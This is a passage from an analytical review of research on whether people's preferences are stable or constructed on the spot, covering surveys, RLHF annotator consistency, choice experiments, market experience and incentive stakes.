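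There is little evidence on how stable values are over long periods. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* identifies only these two earlier studies as taking a true lifespan approach to adults' values, and notes that most others covered three years or less. The available evidence suggests that adults' basic values are fairly settled but that a single round of questions measures them crudely. A clerk who asks a traveller once how much security matters to her therefore learns less from her answer than he would if her values were permanent and well measured.

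### Risk attitudes and risky choices

Appetite for risk provides a more direct test of the compromise, because researchers have measured it in both general and specific ways. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 respondents. For some measures, people say how willing they are to take risks. For others, they report how often they do something risky, such as drinking. The rest are tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon.

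The researchers fitted a model that separates random error from real change by tracking how correlations fall as the time between measurements grows. Average reliability was 0.61 for people's descriptions of their willingness to take risks, 0.60 for their reports of how often they took risks, and only 0.25 for the tasks. About three quarters of the variation in scores on a typical task was therefore random error.

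The general self-descriptions were more reliable than the specific choices, which seems to support the compromise, but the reports of behaviour don't fit it. Their reliability ranged from 0.18 for ethical risks to 0.91 for smoking. How many cigarettes someone smokes is a very specific question, so specific answers can evidently be very stable. The 0.91 may reflect addiction as well as preference, though.

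The tasks may also measure people's preferences poorly. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that a tightly structured task can override people's usual tendencies, and that scores may depend on how well people handle numbers. When people describe themselves, they can draw on many remembered episodes. Longer measures were generally more reliable, but length can't explain the gap, because most of the tasks had several trials while most of the self-reports consisted of one question.

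The different kinds of measure also barely agreed with each other, with average correlations of around 0.1 or less. Noise alone would not produce such low figures. If self-descriptions and tasks measured exactly the same thing, their reliabilities would limit the correlation to about

√(0.61 × 0.25) = 0.39.

The observed figure is about a quarter of that. A traveller may sincerely say every year that she dislikes risk, yet an agent who relies on this to predict whether she will accept a tight connection could easily be wrong.

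### Converse's coin-tossers

The political scientist Philip Converse made the best-known case that many people have no opinion on specific issues they are asked about. In a 1964 essay, he examined a panel of Americans who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. People's answers correlated weakly from one interview to the next, and on that question the correlation was about as weak over two years as over four. Converse concluded that a minority held firm opinions and many others answered more or less at random. Researchers use the term "non-attitude" for an answer from someone who has no opinion.

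In *Position*, which applies Converse's idea to AI training, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) say that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. They also report that the pattern of answers changes dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

Christopher Achen, another political scientist, replied in 1975 that vague questions caused most of the instability. When he corrected for measurement error, people's opinions looked much more stable. He also found that education and interest in politics only weakly predicted how noisy a person's answers were. If ignorance caused the instability, uninformed people's answers should have been much noisier than those of informed people.

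A simplified example shows why the dispute was so hard to settle. Suppose the public divides evenly on a yes-or-no question, and any two rounds of answers correlate at 0.3. Perhaps 30 percent of people have fixed opinions and the other 70 percent toss a coin each time. Or perhaps everyone has a fixed opinion, but the question is so vague that each person gives the wrong answer 23 percent of the time. If p is the chance of a correct answer, the correlation is then

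(2p − 1)² = (2 × 0.77 − 1)² ≈ 0.3.

Three interviews cannot distinguish between these publics. In both, 47.5 percent of people give the same answer all three times, and every other pattern of answers is as common in one public as in the other. A fourth interview would separate them only slightly, because 39 percent of people would give the same answer every time in the public with coin-tossers and 36 percent would in the public with a vague question.

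Achen's correction also assumes part of its conclusion, because it treats a person's true opinion as the average of the answers she would give if someone could ask her repeatedly. By that definition, someone who answers by tossing a coin has a perfectly stable true opinion exactly in the middle. A model of this kind can therefore indicate that true opinions hardly change even when many people have none.

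In 2008, Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder tried to reduce the noise by averaging people's answers to many questions on the same broad subject. The averages were much more stable than the single answers. We would expect this if the errors were independent, because they partly cancel out. If each question has reliability ρ, the average of k similar questions has reliability

ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

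With ρ = 0.3, ten questions give 0.81.

The same improvement can appear when most people answer at random. Suppose that 30 percent of the public consistently take one side on all ten questions and everyone else tosses a coin for each. People with firm views will be at the two ends of the scale, while the coin-tossers will mostly be near the middle. The averages will again correlate at 0.81 from one round to the next, although 70 percent of people have no opinion on any of the questions. In a related reply in 2019, Sean Freeder, Gabriel Lenz and Shad Turney found stable views mainly among people who knew which positions go together ideologically and agreed with their party. They estimated that only about 20 to 40 percent of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

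Averaging also changes what the researcher measures. The average of ten answers about taxes, housing and public services reflects a general leaning on the role of government, which is closer to a basic value than to an opinion on any one policy. A voter might reliably favour small government and still have no settled view on who should build houses in her town. The 2008 result is therefore good evidence that many people have stable political leanings, but weaker evidence that they have settled answers to individual questions.

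John Zaller proposed in 1992 that people hold a mixture of considerations about an issue and answer based on whichever ones are on their minds. This resembles Fischhoff's partial perspectives. A voter who thinks of her electricity bill one day and of corporate greed the next may give opposite answers without answering at random. We could learn something about the balance of her considerations by averaging her answers, even if she had never reached an overall view.

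### When a value reaches a specific opinion

A basic value can keep someone's specific opinions steady only if she connects the two. *Hard Issues, Core Values and Vertical Constraint* (1993) examines how people do this for nuclear power. It calls an issue "easy" if people hear how it relates to their values so often that they can hardly avoid learning it. Most issues are "hard", because they are technical and few people outside politics explain them.

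Nuclear power is a hard issue. A woman who cares about nature might support it because reactors don't produce smoke, or oppose it because of the waste. Caring about nature doesn't determine which matters more. She could look to experts and activists for guidance, but they disagreed sharply. In research by Stanley Rothman and Robert Lichter that the article cites, the share who rated nuclear power as safe ranged from 6.4 percent of public-interest group representatives to 98.7 percent of nuclear energy experts.

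According to *Hard Issues, Core Values and Vertical Constraint*, core values shape a person's opinion on a hard issue if political elites explain the connection and the person is paying attention. The public's understanding of nuclear power closely reflected an interpretation that elites favoured and the media promoted. People who followed politics more closely were also more divided by their core values.

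Two people with equally firm values may differ in how firmly they hold a specific opinion, because only one has heard how the value bears on the policy. An opinion can also fit a person's values well and still owe its content to whoever supplied the connection. The article shows that values and opinions lined up at one time, in 1989–90. It has no follow-up data on whether people who had made the connection gave steadier answers later, though it would be surprising if they didn't.

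### Ratings of AI answers

Companies that train language models collect many specific judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's answers. A second model learns to predict these judgements, and developers train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many of these judgements are non-attitudes or constructed preferences, and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine the judgements.

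The researchers analysed two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for answers they received in conversations with language models. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests that someone might make to an AI system, on a scale from 0 to 100. Neither dataset came from a planned retest, so the researchers looked for cases where the same person had rated very similar material more than once.

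In PRISM, the researchers found 683 such pairs, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them. Only 65 of those 136 pairs involved the same answer from the AI. In the rest, the person had scored two different answers to the same or nearly the same prompt, and she might have had good reason to score them differently. When the researchers also required the answers to come from the same model, 44 exact repeats remained.

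All 44 were cases in which the scores differed by 15 points or more, so they can't show how often people contradict themselves. The researchers classified the pairs using their own judgement, and acknowledge that others might classify borderline cases differently:

| Classification | Pairs | Average difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 |
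| Measurement artefact, such as careless reading | 4 | 31.0 |
| Genuine but not fully formed preference | 1 | 22.0 |

One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. It is hard to see what lasting preference could produce those scores. She may also have been reacting to the rest of the conversation or to other answers on the screen. The researchers found that every inconsistency about generic content, such as greetings, was a non-attitude. That result is less informative because one of their criteria for a non-attitude was that nobody could plausibly have a stable preference about the content.

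The PluriHarms data include three pairs of requests that were judged equivalent, which makes it possible to test the effect of rewording. In 71 percent of 281 comparisons, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, and in 17 percent they were more than 30 points apart. One person rated two requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. The large gaps occurred mainly on technical requests. They made up 24 percent of comparisons for the reactor requests, but only 5 percent for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives.

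The best-known result in *Position* is that removing inconsistent annotators, as the people who rate such material are called, flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. "Inconsistent" has a different meaning here. The researchers sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes and measured how much a person's ratings varied across different requests on the same theme. They then divided this by the variation they would expect in a random set of her ratings:

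inconsistency = variance within the theme / expected variance in a random set.

This measure compares an annotator's ratings of different requests in the same category, not repeated ratings of the same request. Suppose two requests fall under violence, one about how to sharpen a kitchen knife and the other about how to stab someone. A careful annotator would rate them very differently, so she would look less consistent than someone who rated both at 90.

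The researchers split annotators at the median on this measure, repeatedly drew groups of five, and counted a request as harmful if most of the group rated it above 50. Compared with groups drawn from all annotators, groups from the more consistent half gave a different verdict on 17 prompts, and groups from the less consistent half on 11. The researchers don't explain how they got the figure of 18.6 percent from these counts. Removing a random half of the annotators would probably flip some close verdicts too, and comparing the results with that baseline would show how much of the effect comes from inconsistency.

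The more consistent half also rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive. The measure may account for part of this, since someone who rates nearly everything on a harmful theme at the top of the scale has little room to vary. The flipped verdicts are still a practical warning that the choice of annotators can decide what a model learns to treat as harmful, but they are not good evidence that the removed annotators had no preferences.

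Two further results suggest that random answering was not widespread. On average, annotators' ratings varied less within a theme than within random sets of their ratings, so most annotators were responding to the subject. Their age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted how inconsistent they were, and inconsistency depended more on the theme than on the person. Achen had found much the same about voters and took it as a reason to examine the questions more closely.

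Even a very small planned retest is more informative. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which people compared pairs of AI answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgement | Same answer preferred again | Share |
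|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Strong preferences held up better than slight ones, as one would expect if people can partly tell how settled they are. But a 15-point gap in samples this small could easily be chance, especially since all the judgements came from only ten people. About a quarter of even the strong preferences did not recur. The researchers trained and tested their model only on pairs that people had called "much better", which probably gave them steadier data but left out the cases where people found the choice difficult.

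### Why a stable answer may still be new

Even if all ten participants had made every choice the same way again, they could have formed their preferences during the first session and remembered them three days later. A researcher can make recall harder by leaving a longer gap or adding other questions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items between a rating and its repeat. This makes people less likely to remember particular answers, but a person may forget the question and keep the opinion it led her to form.

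An arbitrary influence can even make answers look more reliable. Suppose people's own tastes contribute a variance of 100 to their ratings and random error contributes another 100. The retest correlation is 100/200, or 0.5. Now suppose that the first questionnaire shows half of them a high number and half a low one, pushing their ratings up or down by 10 points, and that the push lasts, as it did across the rounds of Ariely and colleagues' sound experiments. This adds 100 to the lasting variance, so the correlation rises to

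(100 + 100) / (100 + 100 + 100) = 0.67.

The questionnaire has distorted everyone's answers, and the retest makes it look like a better instrument.

People can also consistently answer a question that the researcher didn't mean to ask. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. Each could give the same ratings when asked again, and Ghafouri and colleagues point out that no consistency check would reveal the difference. The researcher would have to ask them what they thought the word meant.

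To find out whether the first question created the preference, a researcher could leave a random half of the sample out of the first round and question everyone in the second. If people questioned twice lean a different way from those questioned once, or hold their views more firmly, the first question probably had some effect. If the two groups answer alike, it probably had little effect, though people in both may still be working out their answers from the same basic values each time.

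## How familiarity and repeated choice settle preferences

Gregory and colleagues' ordering of goods, from groceries to wilderness, follows how much practice people have had at buying them. If a shopper has firmer views on milk than on a marsh, practice is an obvious explanation. But "practice" covers several things, and she may have had only one of them.

### Four kinds of experience

A person can know about an option, have used it, have often chosen between it and others, and have received feedback on how well her choices suited her. With milk, all four usually occur together, but with flights a person can easily have some without the others. Our traveller knows about the early flight if a colleague has described it. If her firm books her travel, she may have taken it forty times without ever choosing it. An assistant who books flights for the whole office chooses every day but never flies,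 and gets feedback only when someone complains.

The ordering from groceries to wilderness mixes familiarity with repeated choice. A family uses its house every day but may have chosen a house only once. A hiker may have walked in the same wilderness for thirty years without ever having to choose between it and a sum of money.

### Twenty rounds of unpleasant noise

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, start from the view that people construct their preferences when they are new to a kind of product and develop stable ones with experience. They wanted to know which part of experience does the work. In their first study, 84 students judged unpleasant sounds, which differed in loudness, in length and in the number of points a student earned by listening. The researchers told the students that most of their pay would depend on the points. Each student went through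 20 practice rounds in one of four groups:

| Group | What they did in each round | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Read a description of one sound | Knowledge |
| Trial | Read the description and heard the sound | Use |
| Easy choice | Chose between two sounds, one of them plainly worse, and heard the one they chose | Choice, with feedback |
| Hard choice | Did the same with two sounds that each had some advantage | Effort |

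For example, one sound lasted six seconds at loudness 6 and was worth 0.15 points. In the easy group, the alternative was the same noise for 0.13 points, so the choice required no thought. In the hard group, the alternative was louder and was worth 0.40 points. Comparing neighbouring groups should isolate the effects of use, choice and effort. No comparison isolates the effect of feedback, because both choice groups heard whatever they had chosen.

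All the students then chose between every pair of ten new sounds, 45 pairs in total, by sliding a marker towards the one they preferred, and heard the sound they chose each time. Finally, they divided 100 points among the ten sounds to show how much they liked each. Hoeffler and Ariely counted a "violation" whenever a student had chosen a sound that she later rated below the alternative. Someone who chose at random would do this about half the time. The researchers also timed each choice and used the distance the student moved the marker as a measure of how sure she felt.

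None of the three planned comparisons showed a significant difference in the total number of violations. But violations became rarer during the test, falling in the trial group from 35 percent of choices in the first block to 21 percent in the last. The decline was significant in every group except the one that had practised on hard choices. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that facing real trade-offs stabilised preferences fastest, so the hard-choice group had less left to learn. But if that group had started the test ahead of the others, it should also have made fewer violations overall. Perhaps it did, but the difference was too small for a study of this size to detect.

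The measure has another weakness, because students gave the ratings at the end. Even if a student's tastes drifted throughout the session without settling, her last few choices would match her ratings better than her first few, because she made them only minutes before the ratings. A researcher could check for this by also asking for ratings at the start and in the middle.

The results on confidence are clearer. Students who had practised on easy choices felt surer of their preferences than those who had practised on hard ones, but they were no more consistent. Hoeffler and Ariely suspect that the first group mistook the easiness of the practice pairs for knowledge of their own tastes. Students who had heard the sounds in practice without choosing began the test confident and became less so, while those who had only read about the sounds gained confidence during it. Confidence seemed a modestly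 useful sign in the small retest of AI answers, but someone who has met only easy cases may be confident for the wrong reason. If the booking site has always offered our traveller a direct flight that was also the cheapest, she'll probably say firmly that she prefers direct flights, but she'll have learned nothing about what she would give up for one.

### Choosing without using

Hoeffler and Ariely's other two studies varied choice but left out use and feedback. In one, 182 students read about pairs of products, such as a 20-inch television for $650 and a 14-inch one for $357. Half of them chose between the products and half only read. Everyone then rated the importance of each attribute and marked a range of acceptable values around that rating. The researchers treated a narrower range as a sign of a more stable preference. Then they added a third product and asked again.

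The students who had chosen gave narrower ranges than those who had only read, who narrowed theirs after the third product appeared. However, the significance levels that Hoeffler and Ariely report correspond to one-sided tests. On the usual two-sided test, the difference between the groups would have a p-value of about 0.11, which is weak evidence that choosing had an effect. The researchers had also asked how important each attribute would be to the average student, so that being unable to afford a $400 bicycle would not affect a student's answer. The narrower ranges therefore reflect more precise beliefs about other students.

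In the third study, 39 students chose according to their own preferences. They made twelve choices, each among three microwave ovens drawn from a set of six, and then rated all six. Their ranges narrowed and their choices became quicker. In the first half, they chose an oven they later rated below another on offer 60 percent of the time, and in the second half they still did so 49 percent of the time. Random choices would go against the later ratings about two thirds of the time, so the students began not far from random.

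The study had no comparison group that looked at the ovens without choosing, so it is hard to say whether the students learned from choosing or from repeatedly seeing the same six products. They became more confident about what mattered in a microwave without cooking with any of the ovens or receiving other evidence about whether they would like one.

### Five years of nappies

Supermarket records cover the kinds of experience these studies lack, because shoppers use what they buy and return to buy again. Marketing researchers have used these records to estimate how often shoppers recall an existing view of a brand and how often they form a new one in the shop. Their data include 2,624 purchases of nappies by 156 American shoppers over five years.

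In their model, a shopper learns about a brand each time she uses a pack. If ω is her impression of its quality so far, ψ² her uncertainty about it, λ her experience with the latest pack and σ² the amount by which experiences vary, her new impression is

ω′ = (ω/ψ² + λ/σ²) / (1/ψ² + 1/σ²).

This is an average that gives more weight to the more certain source. At the shelf, she can recall her overall impression (an inherent preference, in the model's terms), or she can think back over individual packs, such as the one that leaked on a car journey, and form a new impression (a constructed preference). If her memory were perfect, both methods would give the same answer, so the researchers can tell them apart only by assuming that people forget single episodes and general impressions at different rates.

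With those assumptions, shoppers constructed 76 percent of their evaluations of the brands they considered at each purchase. The share was about 39 percent for the brand they bought and 89 percent for the brands they didn't buy. Shoppers were more likely to recall an impression of a brand they had bought many times. They had mostly recalled their view of a brand when they bought the same one as last time, and mostly constructed it when they switched. In about 30 percent of repeat purchases in the model, though, they constructed their view again and chose the same brand.

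The 76 percent is closer to an estimate of how often shoppers judge a brand with only their latest purchase in mind than of how often cues in the shop shape a preference. According to the estimates, general impressions hardly fade, while memories of single packs lose nearly all their influence within about a week. A constructed evaluation therefore depends almost entirely on the last pack or, for a brand the shopper didn't buy last time, on her initial expectation. The model also leaves out displays and advertisements.

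The model also assumes that each brand has one true quality, the same for every family, and this assumption matters more for the question of whether preferences exist beforehand. A brand may fit one baby better than another. The parents would then buy it repeatedly because it suits them, but the model could explain their loyalty only by their memories, their past experiences and chance. It would treat their many purchases as experience that had made their preference firm, when the purchases were actually a result of a firm preference.

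### Taste, habit or accident

The same problem affects any record of repeated choices. Suppose a large number of travellers choose between a direct flight and a connecting one, month after month. In one population, each traveller has a fixed inclination p, which is her probability of booking the direct flight, and these inclinations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In another population, nobody starts with any inclination, but each booking makes the same choice more likely next time. If a traveller has booked the direct flight d times in n trips, then

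P(direct next) = (d + 1) / (n + 2).

Her first choice is a toss-up. If she picks the direct flight, her chance of booking it again rises to 2/3. After a hundred trips, one more booking changes that chance by less than one percentage point. By then she nearly always flies direct, or seldom does, largely because of her first few choices.

These populations produce exactly the same records. The probability of two direct flights in a row is ½ × ⅔ = ⅓ in the second population. In the first, it is the average of p², which is also ⅓. The probabilities also match for every longer sequence of bookings, so even with unlimited data an analyst could not tell travellers who have tastes from those who have only habits.

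He could tell the two populations apart with an experiment. Suppose the airline assigns everyone's first flight at random, and an assigned flight affects a person as much as a chosen one. In the first population, half of all later bookings will be direct, whatever the first flight was. In the second, people who started on the direct flight will book it on two thirds of their later trips, and the others will book it on one third.

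Real shoppers fit neither population exactly. The nappy buyers switched brands less as they made more purchases, whereas both sets of travellers would keep switching at the same rate. The parents' choices were becoming more settled, but this could mean that they had found the brand they liked or that they had stopped looking.

Practice can also change a taste. In Hoeffler and Ariely's example, most people begin by liking light, sweet beers and move on to bitter ones. They don't seem to be correcting a mistake. As novices they really did prefer the sweet beer, so their later taste needn't be one they discovered in Plott's sense.

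### An earlier choice with a decoy

An experimenter can push people's early choices in a random direction, without telling them what to choose, by adding a decoy that makes one option look better. Shen and Liu (2016), in *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences*, did this and then looked for the compromise effect, the tendency to pick the middle of three options, in later choices without the decoy. They took the effect as a sign that a person is unsure how much each attribute matters to her.

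In the first experiment, most students made one choice in each of six categories, such as toothpaste and maple syrup. Some chose between two options, and others had a decoy as well. A small control group skipped this step. After a five-minute distraction, everyone chose from sets of three in which the new option was a compromise between the original two. The control group picked the compromise 49 percent of the time, those who had chosen between two options 47 percent, and those who had seen decoys 31 percent.

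The first two figures are similar, so students who had already compared the same two toothpastes were about as drawn to the middle one as students who had never thought about them. That is hard to reconcile with Hoeffler and Ariely's claim that a single choice stabilises a preference.

Shen and Liu think that the decoys helped students work out how much they cared about each attribute. A simpler possibility is that the students learned that the middle option was a bad buy. In the lists that Shen and Liu print, the decoy always comes second of three, and so does the compromise in the later sets. This explanation depends on the students having seen the options in that order.

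The second experiment used six choices between computers, one with a faster processor and the other with more memory. For one group, each set also included a decoy that made the computer with more memory look better. Students then made a final choice without decoys:

| Final choice | No decoys earlier (88 students) | Decoys earlier (93 students) |
|---|---|---|
| More memory | 5 (6%) | 17 (18%) |
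| Compromise | 40 (45%) | 41 (44%) |
| Faster processor | 43 (49%) | 35 (38%) |

This time the decoys made no difference to how many students chose the compromise. Shen and Liu report an effect only after adjusting for how often each student had earlier chosen the computer with more memory. Among students who had chosen it equally often, those who had not seen decoys had 2.35 times the odds of picking the compromise.

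That adjustment compares different kinds of people. The decoys led students to choose more memory 3.5 times out of six on average, compared with 1.8 times for students who didn't see them. A student who chose it three times without decoys probably liked memory a good deal. One who chose it three times with decoys may have preferred a fast processor all along, and could go back to choosing it once the decoys were gone. She would then avoid the compromise because of her original preference, without having learned anything from the decoys.

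The top row of the table is better evidence, because Shen and Liu assigned the decoys at random and the result needs no adjustment. Three times as many students chose the computer with more memory if decoys had favoured it earlier, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. An accident of the early choices had carried over into a later one, as it does among the travellers who have only habits. But the great majority of students in both groups chose something else, so it didn't carry over for most people. The early and later choices were also only five minutes apart, and the students didn't receive the computers they chose. Shen and Liu note that other researchers disagree about how long such influences last. Tali Sharot and colleagues found that they could last for years, while the job ratings in Simon and colleagues' experiment had mostly drifted back within minutes.

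### Traders who learn to swap

John List's experiments with sports card collectors examine the endowment effect, people's reluctance to part with something merely because they have it. In 1989, Jack Knetsch found that 89 percent of people given a mug kept it when offered a chocolate bar instead, and 90 percent of those given the chocolate kept that. In 2003 and 2004, List reported that experienced card traders behaved much more as standard economics predicts. But people who don't mind swapping may be the ones who become traders. To rule this out, List gave people trading experience himself in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2011).

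He recruited 60 visitors to a card show near Chicago who normally made no trades. Each received one of two pieces of memorabilia for filling in a survey and could then swap it for the other. The hour at which people arrived determined whether they also got a parting gift of cards worth about $25, to trade with the dealers. Every trade earned them a ticket in a lottery for $500. List repeated the test in December and February with new pairs of goods:

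| | September | December | February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped, no induced trading | 13% | 11% | 21% |
| Swapped, induced trading | 10% | 34% | 55% |

If people ignore what they happen to hold, about half should swap. Suppose a share a of them prefer good A. Half of the group receive A, and 1 − a of these will swap. The other half receive B, and a of these will swap. The total is

½(1 − a) + ½a = ½,

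however popular A is. The inexperienced visitors were far below that level and the induced traders ended slightly above it.

The traders had lost a bias towards whatever they already held, but we cannot tell from the swapping rate whether they had settled preferences. People who had no preference and tossed a coin would also swap half the time.

List himself offers two other possible explanations. People he had rewarded for trading may have felt they were supposed to trade, and the groups were small enough for chance to play a part. The goods were also different every time, so six months of dealing in cards can hardly have taught these people how much they liked a piece of memorabilia they had never seen, and more likely taught them something about trading.

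In one of List's earlier studies, people who made eleven or more trades a month in the card market were also less reluctant to swap mugs and chocolate bars. List suggested that experienced traders are more certain of their preferences. In *A Shock Therapy Against the “Endowment Effect”*, Engelmann and Hollard (2009) find it hard to see why trading cards would make anyone more certain about mugs. They distinguish choice uncertainty, which is doubt about how much the goods are worth to you, from trade uncertainty, which is doubt about the exchange itself, such as whether there is a hidden cost or whether refusing a gift will offend someone.

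Their experiment, with 74 participants in Martinique, was designed to change only trade uncertainty. In each of three rounds, people received one of two everyday goods, such as coffee or rice, and had five minutes to trade with each other. In some sessions, they could keep whatever they had at the end. In others, they could keep a good only if they had traded for the other kind. Everyone then received either a rewritable DVD or a packet of paper, and could swap it in private. Only those who had been free to trade, rather than forced to, showed a clear endowment effect.

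Engelmann and Hollard conclude that people learn this lesson slowly in markets because they avoid the trades that would reassure them. Similarly, someone who expects to dislike celeriac never tries it, and so never finds out whether they like it. Forced trading may also have led people to think the experimenters approved of swapping, as List's lottery tickets may have done. But if the effect did come from trade uncertainty, many people who kept their mugs did not show by doing so that they lacked preferences. They may have known quite well which good they liked and hesitated over the exchange.

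Experience in a market doesn't remove every inconsistency in people's preferences. List (2002) found that even professional sports card dealers could value a bundle less when it contained more cards. Ariely and colleagues found that arbitrary starting figures continued to influence prices in repeated markets.

### Goods that nobody buys

At the wilderness end of the ordering, people can't practise buying and selling, so List suggests borrowing a correction from goods where they can. In his 2004 data, experienced traders asked about $17 less to give something up than inexperienced ones did, but offered only $2 to $4 more to acquire it. If experience moves people towards their true values, an inexperienced person's buying price is much closer to the truth than her selling price. Taking $3 as the change in the buying price, the true value is

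V = (17 × buying price + 3 × selling price) / 20.

Correcting for inexperience would put the value of a marsh at $43 for someone who would pay $40 to protect it and demand $60 to lose it. List presents this as an illustration that needs much more research. The correction assumes that experienced traders' prices are the true ones, and that an inexperienced person makes the same errors with a marsh as with a sports card. If traders mainly learn not to fear an exchange, the correction adjusts for that fear but not for a person's never having worked out what the marsh is worth to her.

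People's experience of the environment comes mostly from using it. An angler who has fished a river for twenty years has had plenty of feedback on which stretches suit her, so she should be able to say which of two she would rather see restored. But she may never have decided how much money a restored stretch is worth, and her years of fishing give her no practice at that. Familiarity with a good doesn't guarantee a well-founded price even where there is a market. Gregory and colleagues cite a study in which the sums people said they would pay, for ordinary market goods as well as environmental ones, were poorly correlated with attributes that should have affected those sums.

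A researcher could adapt the test for discovered tastes to find out whether using a river makes the value people state for it more precise. The researcher would give each group a different starting figure and ask each person more than once to see how much their answers vary. The researcher would also have to assign the visits, because people who already care about the river visit it more.

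## Whether higher stakes settle preferences

Economists who distrust answers about rivers and unpleasant noises can object that little depended on them. In 1986, Richard Thaler listed the ways economists dismiss awkward experiments, including the reply that people will get it right if the stakes are large enough. That could mean that people think harder when more depends on their answer, or that they already have settled preferences on important matters because they had reason to think about them before anyone asked.

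Either claim can be true of a person without the other. Suppose our traveller is flying to an interview for a job she badly wants. She may study the connection times for an hour instead of her usual minute, yet have started with no idea how much risk she would accept. But if she decided years ago never to travel for work on her daughter's birthday, she can turn down a trip on that date immediately.

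### Raising the payoffs

Economists tested the claim about effort on preference reversals, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. As Slovic recounts, David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit the finding as it applied to economics. They listed thirteen possible objections, including that people might behave oddly around the psychologists who ran the experiments. The reversals remained when Grether and Plott offered special incentives, controlled for the order of the questions, let participants say they were indifferent, checked whether participants were bargaining, and ran the sessions themselves.

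In 1982, Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel raised the face value of the payoffs and made one bet in each pair worth more on average than the other. Reilly put the money on a desk in front of each participant and increased the possible losses. He saw somewhat fewer preference reversals than Grether and Plott had, but still a substantial number. He continued to hope that stronger incentives and more information would eliminate them.

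Higher payoffs may not have given people much more reason to be careful, though. Experimenters often set the payment as Ariely and colleagues did for their sounds, by drawing a random offer and buying the bet only if it is above the participant's price. Suppose a bet is worth v to her, she asks for a higher sum s, and the offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and M. Her mistake matters only if the offer falls between v and s, when she refuses a sale she should have accepted. Her average loss is

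L = (s − v)² / 2M.

She loses 5 cents on average if she asks $5 for a bet worth $4 and offers go up to $10. If the experimenter makes every amount ten times larger, she loses an average of 50 cents on a bet worth $40. In both cases, asking 25 percent too much costs her only about 1 percent of what the bet is worth.

Experimenters can make mistakes costlier by having people trade. Slovic reports that preference reversals still appeared when Knez and Smith let participants trade bets in an experimental market, and when Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien used an arbitrage procedure to take money from inconsistent participants. Chu and Chu in 1990, and Cox and Grether in 1994, eliminated the reversals in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

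A player who loses $2 whenever her answers conflict has more at stake than one who loses 5 cents, but she also learns that they conflict and gets another try, so the higher stakes may not be why her answers become more consistent. In Cox and Grether's auctions, reversals appeared in the first round whether or not money was at stake, and after five rounds people's bids mostly agreed with their choices. This suggests that repetition and feedback reduced the reversals more than payoffs did. To isolate the effect of stakes, an experimenter would have to assign people to high or low payoffs and, separately, to one round or several.

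People can avoid a penalty for inconsistency by changing either answer. A player who chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot can lower her price or start choosing the long shot. Either change protects her money, so we can't tell from her later consistency which answer, if either, was closer to what she wanted.

### A month's income for a right answer

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases* (2023), paid far more than is usual in such experiments. They recruited 1,236 students in Nairobi, where they could afford to offer a large sample bonuses that would be too expensive for an American laboratory. Each student answered two questions for a flat fee, then two of a different kind with a chance to earn a bonus. Depending on the session, the bonus for a correct answer was either 130 shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings, which was more than the median student's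 monthly income of 12,000.

Some questions had a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, people tend to say that the ball costs 10, when it costs 5. Others asked how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have cancer, which people overestimate because they neglect how rare the disease is, or which cards to turn over to test a rule. These are the approximate shares of correct answers:

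| Task | Small bonus | Bonus 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a tempting wrong answer | 38% | 48% |
| Chance of an event, given as probabilities | 11% | 8% |
| The same kind of problem, given as numbers of cases | 25% | 33% |
| Testing an abstract rule about cards | 19% | 14% |
| Testing a rule about the drinking age | 59% | 62% |

Only the improvement on the tempting questions was statistically significant. The larger bonus did make students work harder, and they spent 39 percent longer on each question. But an extra minute was associated with only about a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of a correct answer. Enke and colleagues suggest that many students needed a different way of looking at the problem rather than more effort. A group of 68 researchers and graduate-level students had predicted that the larger bonus would improve performance by about 25 percent.

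In the remaining task, which tested anchoring, students used a digit of their phone number and their year of birth to generate an obviously arbitrary number close to either 20 or 80. They then estimated quantities such as how many minutes light takes to get from the Sun to Jupiter. Students with the high number gave estimates about 30 points higher on a 0–100 scale, and the size of the bonus made no detectable difference. This strong effect fits Yoon and colleagues' report that anchoring is more reliable in factual estimates than in preferences.

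These tasks all test judgement, not preference, and Enke and colleagues chose them partly because each has a correct answer. The results support the claim that people think harder when enough money is at stake, and count against assuming that thinking harder removes a bias. But they are only indirect evidence about preferences. A student who is wrong about Jupiter may need a fact or a method she lacks. An extra minute might help a student who doesn't know what she wants, or she might use it to find reasons for her first impulse.

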